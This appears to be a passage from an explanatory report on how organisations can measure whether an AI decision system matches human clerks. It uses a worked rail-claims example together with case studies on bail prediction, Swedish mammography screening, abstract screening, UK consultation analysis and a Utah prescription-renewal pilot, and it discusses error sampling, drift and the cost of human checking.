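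An expert panel's answers are a better ground truth. Two or three supervisors decide each test claim without seeing anyone else's answer, then discuss the claims they disagree on. This removes careless mistakes, but not a misreading that all the supervisors learned from the same training course. It is also expensive. Three supervisors spending 20 minutes each on 1,000 claims would take 1,000 hours, or $36,000 even at a clerk's wage.

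Panels work less well when the standard for a correct decision is loose. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), which assesses a tool for sorting public comments, calls ground truth "slippery" because experts can legitimately disagree about what a comment means.

The remaining option is to check decisions against what later happens. Whether a hotel guest cancels or a borrower defaults doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. But outcomes can take years to arrive, and luck affects them, since a sound loan may still go bad. They may also be visible for only some cases. If the rail operator measured its errors by counting successful appeals, a system that paid every claim would appear to make no errors, because claimants who are paid have no reason to appeal.

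### Bail and the missing outcomes

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, is the best-known study of this problem. It compared judges in New York City with an algorithm that predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court if released before trial. The team could check that prediction only for defendants whom a judge had released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

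Using the outcomes of released defendants to estimate how similar jailed defendants would have behaved is risky. Two people may have identical files, but the judge may release the one whose family came to court and jail the other. The released defendants are then safer than their files suggest, so an algorithm that learns from them will underestimate the risk of releasing the rest.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this by using differences between judges. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes they can observe, and let the algorithm jail the ten it rates most dangerous. They can then compare the behaviour of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judges' 80, without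 guessing what any jailed defendant would have done.

The algorithm did better than the judges. Judges had released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. To estimate the algorithm's effect on the whole city, the team had to infer some missing outcomes from similar defendants. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut crime, which here mainly meant failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

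A comparison based on court appearances would be unfair to judges if they had other aims, such as preventing violence or treating racial groups equally. The team checked for this and found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities.

A lender has the same problem, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can find out by lending to a small random sample of them, if it can afford the losses. The rail operator has an easier task, because a supervisor can investigate a refused claim as thoroughly as a paid one. The operator can therefore establish the ground truth for any claim it is willing to spend the time on.

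### Measuring people as well

An operator can't judge whether a 5% error rate is good or bad without knowing how often its clerks are wrong. For example, *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* cites earlier research in which a single person screening abstracts missed about 13% of the relevant studies, so a model that misses 10% in a medical review may be no worse than a person.

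People are also inconsistent. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the bail study, writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's treatment of cases varies from day to day. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* notes that researchers' criteria can shift as they work through a long list of abstracts. A model that handles each abstract separately doesn't have that problem, although its answers may vary if given the same abstract twice.

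The operator can measure clerks' inconsistency by giving the same claims to two clerks, and by giving a clerk some old claims again a few months later. If two clerks each get 4% wrong and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 7.7% of claims. A system that disagrees with a clerk on 7% of claims therefore does so no more often than another clerk would. The operator should mix the test claims into ordinary work, because clerks who know they are being tested will probably take more care.

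### Replays, silent runs and randomised trials

A replay, in which the system decides old cases, is the weakest design, though it is quick and cheap. Replaying 4,000 claims would cost $200 in fees for the AI system. But an old file may contain a letter or note added after the decision, which gives the system information the clerk never had. If the cases were published, the model might also have seen them during training. *Evaluating AI-assisted systematic literature review* reports that an AI workflow found 96.9% of relevant abstracts, but the test data came from open-access reviews, and a model might have been trained on those reviews, including their lists of accepted studies.

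In a silent run, the system decides new cases as they arrive, but only the clerks' decisions take effect. The system has to work with whatever the databases contain that day, and nobody yet knows the answers. The rail operator could collect 4,000 claims this way in about two weeks. *High ambient temperatures and hypertensive disorders of pregnancy* describes a research plan close to a silent run. Two people screen every abstract and make the decisions while a model screens the same abstracts. People also look again at any study that only the model selected, so the model can add a study to the review but never remove one.

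Passengers may behave differently once the system's decisions count. They may appeal more often or learn which phrases get a claim paid. A silent run can't show these reactions, so the operator needs a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether the system or a clerk handles each new claim. It can then compare appeals, complaints and total costs as well as errors. The trial exposes passengers to the system's mistakes, so the operator should first use a replay to discard poor models and a silent run to estimate how often the chosen one is wrong.

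### A thousand claims decided both ways

Suppose the operator's silent run covers 1,000 claims, and supervisors establish the right answer to each.

| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI system right | 920 | 30 |
| AI system wrong | 40 | 10 |

The system is wrong in 50 claims and the clerks in 40, a difference of 1.0 percentage point. To calculate how far chance might have moved that figure, let n be the number of claims, a the number that only the system got wrong, and h the number that only the clerk got wrong. The 95% interval is

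(a − h) / n ± 1.96 × √(a + h − (a − h)² / n) / n.

With 40, 30 and 1,000, this gives a difference of 1.0 ± 1.6 points, or from −0.6 to 2.6. The system might be slightly better than the clerks or noticeably worse. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. That doesn't show the two are equal, because the smaller the test, the more likely it is to miss a real difference.

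With 4,000 claims in the same proportions, the interval narrows to between 0.2 and 1.8 points. The system is now measurably worse than the clerks, but it passes if the operator decided beforehand to accept a shortfall of up to two points.

The comparison is more precise when the system and the clerks decide the same claims, because an unusually hard batch then affects both. With separate batches, each would need about 23% more claims to give an interval of the same width.

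Having the clerk and the system decide the same claims also saves supervisors' time. When there are only two possible answers and the two differ, exactly one is wrong. Claims on which they agree don't affect the difference between their error rates. The operator can therefore estimate that difference by investigating only the 280 disagreements in 4,000 claims, at a cost of about $3,400 if each takes 20 minutes. The supervisor shouldn't know which answer came from the machine. To estimate the error rates themselves, the operator also has to investigate a sample of the claims on which the two agree, since some of those are wrong too.

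### How large a shortfall to accept

The non-inferiority margin is the largest shortfall against human decisions that the organisation will accept in exchange for the saving. Rearranging the cost rule from the comparison of speed and cost gives it directly:

margin = (c_H − c_A − q) / L.

With no checking, the rail operator saves $5.95 a claim. If each error costs $40, it could accept a shortfall of 14.9 points. With a margin of two points, delegation would break even at a loss of $5.95 / 0.02, or about $300 per error, which is more than seven times the operator's estimate. The operator might reasonably choose this stricter margin because passengers bear much of the loss.

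This changes how much testing is necessary. If the operator trusts its $40 figure, the first 1,000 claims are enough, because even the pessimistic end of the interval, 2.6 points, is far below 14.9. If it wants protection against a loss of $300, those 1,000 claims are inconclusive. A system that is one point worse than people would pass a 4,000-claim test that allows a two-point shortfall only about two-thirds of the time. An 80% chance of passing would require about 5,500 claims decided by both the system and people, or a randomised trial with about 6,700 claims in each group.

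The operator has to fix the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who wants the system can look at an upper limit of 2.6 points and then choose a margin of three so that the system passes.

### The alternative annotator test

For some decisions there is no right answer beyond what competent people would say. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a comparison for such work, which they developed for annotators, the people who label data for research. It needs at least three annotators and usually between 50 and 100 cases:

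1. Leave out one annotator. For each case, find the share of the others who gave the same answer as the model, and the share who gave the same answer as the annotator left out.
2. Calculate ρ_f, the share of cases in which the model matched the others at least as well as the annotator did. Calculate ρ_h, the share in which the annotator matched them at least as well as the model did. Ties count towards both.
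3. Test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three clerks and the system each decide the same 100 claims, and the system and the first clerk are both compared with the other two clerks. The system matches those two less well than the first clerk does on eight claims, and better on five. The system therefore does at least as well as the first clerk on 92% of claims (ρ_f), and the clerk does at least as well as the system on 95% (ρ_h). If ε is 0.15, the three-point shortfall is well within the 15-point allowance, even after accounting for chance, so the system wins against this clerk.

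When the remaining clerks are right, ρ_h − ρ_f is the difference between the two error rates. The allowance then serves as a non-inferiority margin, and the operator could use the cost formula to set it at 0.149. Calderon and colleagues instead suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for casual online workers, reasoning that a model saves more when it replaces expensive people. These values ignore the cost of errors, although the team accepts any value that a researcher can justify. The choice can decide the result, since nearly every model in their data passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly every one failed with an allowance below 0.05.

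On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompting. But a poor model can pass when most of the answers are the same. On one dataset, annotators rating the consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time. The model that passed, a small one from Mistral, also gave the top score most of the time, but its ratings across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer answers. A claims office where nearly every claim is valid should do the same, because otherwise a system that always pays would score very well.

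The original test requires the same people to label all the cases, which rarely happens in an office where each claim goes to whoever is free. In November, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. It replaces one human answer per case with the model's and checks whether disagreement within the group rises by more than a set allowance, 10% by default. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Both versions reward agreement with people, so a model would score lower for correcting a mistake that every annotator made.

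### Breast screening in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial is a rare comparison with random assignment, outcomes and a margin fixed in advance. In the standard screening group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested assistance in which the system decided whether a second reading was necessary.

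*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and that the reading workload fell by 44.2%. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, since some would never have caused harm.

The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening has missed them. Counting them also reduces the selective-labels problem, because a cancer that screening missed may be found later. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, analysed data from 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).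 The trial's margin allowed a rate up to 20% higher with AI support, and the upper limit of 1.18 was just within it. The best estimate is 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI support, but an increase of about 32 is also compatible with the data.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret because AI support led to 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would therefore either have been found at a later screening or never have caused harm.

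None of this shows that a machine could read mammograms alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another trial in the same review, comes closer to testing this. It had AI and radiologists read the same mammograms, as in the rail operator's paired test. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04. That ratio only counts cancers found, so it doesn't show how serious the missed ones were.

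Studies with strong designs take a long time. MASAI enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and published its results on interval cancers in January 2026. By then the supplier had a newer version of the software, which gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening in a Norwegian sample, compared with 87.1% for the version used in the trial. Organisations will often have to decide whether a trial of an old version justifies using a newer one.

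### Screening abstracts

Researchers doing a systematic review try to gather every study relevant to a question, so they may have to screen thousands of abstracts to find a few dozen studies.

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews in 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review and would have cut people's screening work by 62% to 97%. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 kept 77% to 89%. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two of Meta's models found only 67.5% and 80% of relevant abstracts, and the researchers concluded that neither should exclude papers on its own. The larger evaluation in *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* covered 20,594 abstracts under blind conditions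 and reported a "practical sensitivity" of 89% to 98%.

The models named here are well behind today's best, so the low scores probably understate what a current model can do. The high scores are also less certain than they look, because one of the five reviews had only 20 eligible studies. A model that finds all 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes medical reviews, has begun a more demanding comparison. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that compares AI tools with people during updates of real reviews. In the usual method, two trained researchers complete each step independently, which is a harder standard to match than one person working alone. The study's design copies pandemic drug trials, which could drop a failing treatment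 and add a new one without starting again. Cochrane advises review authors who want to use AI tools to follow RAISE, a set of recommendations that includes guidance on choosing tools.

In Gartlehner's slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a screening tool is dropped if it finds less than 80% of relevant studies or if the upper end of its confidence interval is below 95%. The slides call the second rule a non-inferiority margin, but it is much more lenient than the rail operator's test, which requires the pessimistic end of the interval to be acceptable. A tool that found 18 of 20 relevant studies would have an interval from 68% to 99% and would stay in the study. A tool that passes both rules is still promising, but passing doesn't prove that it matches people.

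The thresholds come from a survey of users' expectations, not from human performance. If a lone screener really misses 13% of studies, that person would fail the 95% rule in a large enough sample. According to a disclosure in the slides, RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, has an equity investment connected with Nested Knowledge, which makes one of the two tools being tested.

### Consult and the British government's consultations

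The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Consult tool proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit the list, and a language model then decides which themes each response mentions. Assigning themes is a narrow decision repeated many thousands of times. *Government-built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (Horton, 2025) reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in around two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the result.

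The evaluations use the F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found with the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer chooses themes A and C and Consult chooses only A, those shares are 0.5 and 1, and the F1 score, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. In *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) found a score of 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the tool ranked the themes in almost the same order as experts did. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports 0.79 and 0.82 for the water responses, compared with 0.74 between human reviewers.

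The most detailed results come from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers a consultation on disability benefits. Across 70,738 responses, Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer. On another 17,000 responses, pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The team concluded that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer and changed it where necessary. A reviewer's answers differ from Consult's only where that reviewer made changes, while two reviewers' answers can differ wherever either of them did. Even if reviewers changed answers at random, Consult would still appear closer to each of them than they were to one another. Reviewers may also have left doubtful answers alone, since they spent a median of 19 seconds on each response.

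When the Department for Transport tested its own tool, the tool scored 0.75 against people who had sorted the responses without seeing its answers and 0.93 against people who had edited its answers. The two tests used different consultations, so the gap isn't purely an effect of seeing the answers, but it is large enough to make any unblinded score suspect. On some of the questions, the department also compared people with one another, and found that the tool generally agreed with them as well as they agreed among themselves. This comparison is better evidence for this kind of tool than the higher Consult scores.

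Consult did worse on responses from an organised campaign. In the first round, it scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two sets of reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per response, its score rose to 0.86. Such a large rise suggests that the reviewers were working differently or that officials had improved the list of themes, though Incubator for AI found the result encouraging.

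Individual errors can be acceptable in a consultation but not in a claims office. Officials running a consultation mainly want to know which concerns are most common, and the reviewers' changes moved each theme by an average of only half a place in the rankings. Assigning the wrong theme to one person's response barely affects the total. But a passenger whose claim is wrongly refused loses money, even if a wrong payment to someone else keeps the total paid out the same.

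### What average accuracy hides

An error rate or an average loss can hide a few very harmful errors. The MASAI team therefore also compared how serious the interval cancers were, and found 38 larger or more advanced tumours with AI support and 48 without it. Cochrane's study will separate major errors, which could lead to a false conclusion, from moderate errors and harmless differences.

The rail operator can make the same adjustment by adding up dollars instead of errors. If every error costs $40, the system's extra errors in the 1,000-claim test cost $0.40 a claim. Suppose instead that the 40 errors only the system made cost $60 each, and the 30 that only the clerks made cost $30 each. The system's errors then cost $1.50 a claim more than the clerks'. The system is still worth using because it saves $5.95 a claim, but treating all errors as equally costly would have understated the harm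 by almost three-quarters.

An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose 5% of claims come from passengers who write poor English, and the system gets 15% of those wrong. If it gets about 4.5% of the others wrong, its overall error rate is still 5%. The 1,000-claim test would include only about 50 claims from these passengers, and seven errors among them would suggest a rate anywhere between 6% and 27%. The operator should deliberately collect several hundred claims from any group it is worried about.

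Both British evaluations looked for such differences. Consult scored 0.819 on responses from people with a disability or health condition and 0.815 on those from people without one, though again the reviewers had seen its answers. The Department for Transport used blind comparisons and found no systematic disadvantage for any group it could test. Its data included only 11 respondents aged 70 or over and seven without formal qualifications, too few to draw conclusions about either group.

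An average error rate also doesn't show whether many of the errors have the same cause. Suppose the system misreads a rule about tickets that cover two train companies, and the rule decides 2% of claims. The system will get all 20 of those claims wrong in the 1,000-claim test, and they will make up two-fifths of its errors. Running the model three times and taking the majority answer won't help if it misreads the rule every time, but rewriting one instruction might cut the error rate from 5% to 3%, below the clerks' 4%. The operator should therefore sort the errors by the rule involved before rejecting a system.

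Repeated errors also make a test less informative than its size suggests. If the operator takes its 4,000 claims from 40 days, each day's claims may share the same broken signal and the same disputed rule. With 100 claims from each day and a correlation of just 0.02 between claims from the same day, the interval widens from 0.2–1.8 points to between −0.4 and 2.4, and the system no longer passes the two-point test. The operator can avoid this by drawing its claims at random from the whole year.

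The system and the clerks can also make the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about two of the 1,000 claims, since 5% of 4% is 0.2%. In the operator's test, both were wrong on ten. Some claims are hard for anyone who reads the same file, and a supervisor who investigates only disagreements will miss the mistakes that the system and the clerks share.

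## How much continuing human checking is needed, and what does it cost?

A test before launch measures the error rate of one version of a model on one set of cases under one set of rules. Drift is a later change in the model, the cases or the rules that alters that error rate. An organisation that no longer decides cases itself can easily miss it.

The rail operator's 5% error rate is an average across easy and hard claims. In the selective automation example, the system got 40% of the 5,000 hardest claims wrong and about 3% of the other 95,000. If a stormy winter raises the share of hard claims from 5% to 15%, the system's overall error rate rises to 8.7%, even though the model hasn't changed. The error rate for clerks, who get 10% of the hard claims wrong, would rise only from 4% to about 4.6%.

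A change in the rules can do more damage. Suppose the government cuts the minimum delay for compensation from 60 minutes to 30, and nobody updates the system's instructions. The system will refuse every passenger who arrived between 30 and 60 minutes late. Clerks would probably have heard about the change from a colleague within days.

Suppliers also replace their models. A new version may be better on average but misapply a rule that the old one applied correctly. The operator can guard against this by keeping 1,000 claims with known answers and running each new version on them before it goes live. That costs about $50, and a supervisor only has to check the claims whose answers changed. But stored claims can't reveal a change in the cases or the rules, so the operator also has to check recent decisions.

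### Measuring the error rate

Reviewers can measure how often the system is wrong by checking a sample of its decisions, but they can correct only the errors in the cases they read.

For a random sample, the number of claims needed to measure an error rate e to within d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) / d².

Measuring a 5% rate to within one point therefore takes 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 claims. A clerk decides each one without seeing the system's answer, at the usual cost of $6. Repeating this every quarter takes 7,300 claims and costs about $44,000 a year, or $0.44 for each of the operator's 100,000 claims.

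A supervisor still has to settle the claims where the clerk and the system disagree. They disagreed on 7% of claims in the 1,000-claim test, which would mean about 510 claims a year. At 20 minutes each, settling them would cost about $6,000 more a year. The supervisor should also check a few of the claims where the clerk and the system agree.

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of claims, so an operator with a million claims a year needs the same 7,300 checks as one with 10,000. The larger operator pays 4.4 cents a claim for them, while the smaller one would pay $4.38 and lose most of its saving. The smaller operator should accept a rougher figure. Measuring to within two points takes only about 456 claims, a quarter as many as measuring to within one point.

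The timing of the checks also matters. Suppose a fault raises the error rate from 5% to 15% at the start of a quarter, and the operator draws its whole sample at the end. By then the fault has caused 2,500 extra wrong decisions, worth $100,000. If the operator instead spreads the same sample over the year, it checks about 140 claims a week and should find about 21 errors in the first week of the fault instead of seven. A week of the fault costs about $7,700. Slow changes are harder to detect, because two quarterly samples have to differ by about 1.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

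At $0.44 a claim, measurement costs almost nine times as much as the system. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect such gaps to widen across the economy. In their theoretical model, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating work, while limits on human time keep the cost of verifying it from falling. They treat keeping an AI system in line with people's intentions as continuing maintenance, which fits the problem of drift well. But their argument concerns AI agents with broad freedom to act. For a narrow decision, the cost of measurement per case falls as volume grows, although the total cost of reading every case rises.

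### When reading every decision pays

Suppose a clerk reads each of the system's decisions before it takes effect. Reading takes 4 minutes, less than deciding from scratch, and costs $2.40 a claim. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI decisions that the clerk notices and corrects, and it depends on how people work with the system. At an assumed catch rate of 60%, reading prevents errors worth 5% × 60% × $40, or $1.20 a claim, which is half of what the reading costs.

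Reading only half the decisions wouldn't help, because it would halve both amounts. Let s be the share of decisions that a clerk reads, v the cost of reading one, and k the catch rate. The total cost of a claim is

c_A + s × v + e_A × L × (1 − s × k).

Collecting the terms that contain s gives

c_A + e_A × L + s × (v − k × e_A × L).

The cost changes in a straight line as s rises, so the cheapest choice is always at one end. The operator should read every decision if k × e_A × L is greater than v, and none if it is smaller. The break-even error rate is

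e_A = v / (k × L) = $2.40 / (0.6 × $40) = 10%.

This is a version of the all-or-none rule that the statistician W. Edwards Deming described in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) for a factory that receives parts from a supplier. If inspecting a part costs k₁ and letting a defective one into the product costs k₂, the factory should inspect every part when the share of defective parts is above k₁ / k₂ and none when it is below. Deming assumed that the inspector finds every defect. If the rail operator's reader also caught every error, the break-even error rate would be $2.40 / $40, or 6%, so at a 5% error rate reading would still cost more than it saved.

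The rule assumes that the error rate is known and stable, and that nobody can tell in advance which decisions are more likely to be wrong. It also assumes that clerks catch the same share of errors however much they read, and that they never overturn a correct decision. If they overturned 1% of the correct ones, the new errors would cost $0.38 a claim and reduce the benefit of reading from $1.20 to $0.82.

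When the rule calls for no checking, the operator can skip checks meant to correct errors, but it still has to sample some decisions to know whether the error rate is 5% or has risen above 10%. Deming also recommended looking at some of the incoming material for information when the rule called for no inspection.

The result also depends on the $40. Reading every decision costs $240,000 a year and prevents 3,000 errors, or $80 per error prevented. If a wrong decision costs more than $80, reading them all saves money at the present error rate. An operator that counts only its own losses will read too few decisions, because it pays for all the reading while passengers bear much of the cost of a wrong refusal. Catalini and colleagues describe the same incentive more broadly, saying that a firm that deploys unverified AI systems keeps the gains while others share the risk.

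### What checking does to the saving

Quarterly sampling adds $0.44 a claim, which is q in the cost rule. This raises the AI system's total from $2.05 to $2.49 a claim, compared with $7.60 for a clerk, and reduces the yearly advantage from $555,000 to $511,000. The break-even error rate falls from 18.9% to about 17.8% (4% + $5.51 / $40). Sampling therefore costs about 8% of the advantage and lets the operator detect whether the rest is disappearing.

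The operator also needs people who can still do the checking. Redeciding 7,300 claims takes about 1,200 hours a year, less than one full-time job, while the original work would have occupied about ten people. If the one remaining clerk leaves, nobody in the office has recent experience of deciding claims. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Missing Junior Loop" for the general problem that automation removes the routine work through which people become expert checkers. If a few part-time clerks decided the hardest claims and also did the sampling, the office would keep the skill at little extra cost.

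### Checking risky claims more often

Deming's rule leads to a different decision once the operator can tell which claims are riskier. On the 5,000 hardest claims, the system's error rate is 40%, above the 10% at which reading starts to save more than it costs. Reading them costs $12,000 a year and prevents 1,200 errors, worth $48,000. On the other 95,000, where about 3% of decisions are wrong, reading would still lose money.

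| Arrangement | Checking cost per claim | Remaining error rate | Total cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, no checking | $0 | 5% | $2.05 |
| AI system, quarterly sample | $0.44 | 5% | $2.49 |
| Sample, and a clerk reads the 5,000 hardest | $0.56 | 3.8% | $2.13 |
| Sample, and a clerk reads every decision | $2.84 | 2% | $3.69 |
| Clerks decide everything | – | 4% | $7.60 |

Reading the system's decision on a hard claim is also slightly cheaper than having a clerk decide it, at $8.80 a claim compared with $10, counting the remaining errors. It is no longer cheaper if readers catch less than about 53% of the errors on these claims.

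Weighting the sample towards risky claims also makes measurement cheaper. The most efficient split makes each group's number of checks proportional to its size times √(e × (1 − e)), where e is the group's error rate. For the rail operator, this means checking about 180 hard claims and 1,220 others. These 1,400 checks measure the overall error rate as precisely as 1,825 checks from a purely random sample, and save about $10,000 a year.

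The operator then has to correct for the weighting when it calculates the error rate. The 1,400 claims would contain about 110 errors, or 7.9%, because hard claims make up 13% of the sample but only 5% of the real total. Multiplying each group's error rate by its true share and adding the results gives the correct figure of 5%. Every claim must also have some chance of being selected. If the operator never samples claims under $20 because they look safe, its checks will miss any errors in them.

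### Errors too rare for a sample

Some errors are so costly that even a very low rate matters, and a sample may contain none of them. If such an error occurs in a share p of cases, the chance that n random cases are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n.

After n checks that find no errors, the operator can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at that confidence takes about 3,000 checks with no errors found, or about 5,000 if the checkers would recognise only 60% of the errors.

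Suppose a refusal occasionally breaches discrimination law and leads to a $20,000 settlement. If the operator checks 7,300 claims in a year and finds no such refusal, the true rate could still be 1 in 2,400. At that rate, the operator would pay about 41 settlements a year, totaling $820,000, which is more than the $511,000 advantage of using the system. To be confident that settlements would cost less than that advantage, the operator would need to check about 11,700 claims without finding such a refusal.

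Sampling becomes impractical for still rarer errors. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 checks with no errors found, which is three years of claims at the operator's volume. The operator has to limit the damage in other ways, for example by sending any claim that mentions a disability or an injury to a clerk, whatever the system's confidence. Test claims written to provoke the error can reveal a fault, but if they reveal none, the operator still doesn't know how often the error occurs in real claims.

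### Using a second AI system as a checker

A second AI system could read every decision for a few cents each and flag those that look wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones. It would flag 5,900 claims a year, of which 4,000 are wrong. If clerks read only the flagged claims and correct 60% of the wrong ones, they prevent 2,400 errors, worth $96,000. Their reading costs about $14,000 and the second system $5,000. If clerks read every decision instead, they would prevent 600 more errors, but their reading would cost $240,000.

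Flagging would save money even if the second system were much worse and caught only 20% of the wrong decisions. Clerks would still prevent 600 errors, saving $24,000, at a total cost of about $12,000.

A weak second system is far more dangerous when used to measure the error rate. It would flag only 2.9% of decisions, and an operator who took that as the error rate would think the system more accurate than the clerks, when its true error rate is 5%. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence because the two systems can share blind spots. The risk is greatest when both use the same model, but even two unrelated models will miss the same error if it depends on a fact outside the file, such as an unrecorded call to the helpline. People checking the sample therefore need their usual access to colleagues and records.

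Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, offers a way to use machine labels for measurement without trusting them. It takes the machine's estimate from a large number of cases and corrects it with the machine's average mistake on a small number that people have also checked. For N cases with machine labels f and n cases that also have human labels Y, the estimate is

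(average of f over N cases) + (average of Y − f over n cases).

Here f is 1 if the second system flags a decision and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it's right. Suppose the better of the two checkers flags 5.9% of a quarter's 25,000 claims. People check a random sample of 1,215 of the 25,000 and find 12 wrong decisions that the checker missed and 23 correct ones that it flagged. The correction is (12 − 23) / 1,215, or −0.9 percentage points, so the estimated error rate is 5.0%.

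This estimate is as precise as one from 1,825 human checks alone. The operator saves about $14,600 a year in clerks' time, or a little under $10,000 after paying for the second system. The method stays valid if the second system is unreliable, but it may cost more than it saves. If the second system missed half the wrong decisions and flagged 5% of the right ones, the operator would need about 3,100 human checks a quarter, more than it would need without the second system. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving unreliable labels less weight.

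People have to repeat their checks every quarter because last quarter's correction may be wrong for this quarter's claims. The second system also drifts, and its supplier can replace the model.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) limits the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. The system can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It either approves a renewal or passes a doubtful case to a physician, so the plan is a form of one-sided delegation.

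Under the plan, human checking decreases in three phases. Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 after it has gone. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month. A language model also reviews all patient interactions in all three phases.

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), citing Politico, describes a stricter version of the first phase, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes, so physicians would review up to 2,250 prescriptions. The drugs range from vitamin C to blood thinners such as apixaban, where a mistake can cause serious bleeding. A review of 250 patients in total might include only a handful who take a blood thinner.

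By the 3/n rule, finding no harmful errors in 250 renewals is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%, and finding none in 1,250 is consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 400. The 5–10% sample in the last phase is harder to interpret because precision depends on the number of checks rather than the share. If the system handled 200 renewals a month, a 10% sample would be 20 cases, and finding no errors would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. At 20,000 a month, a 10% sample would be 2,000 cases, enough to measure a 5% error rate to within one percentage point. A minimum number of checks per month, set separately for the riskier drugs, would be a better requirement.

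Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. In results for the first five months, released in May, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

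The 91% is the more useful figure because only the doubtful recommendations went to a second physician, who could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair check would also have sent the second physician some recommendations that the first had approved. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

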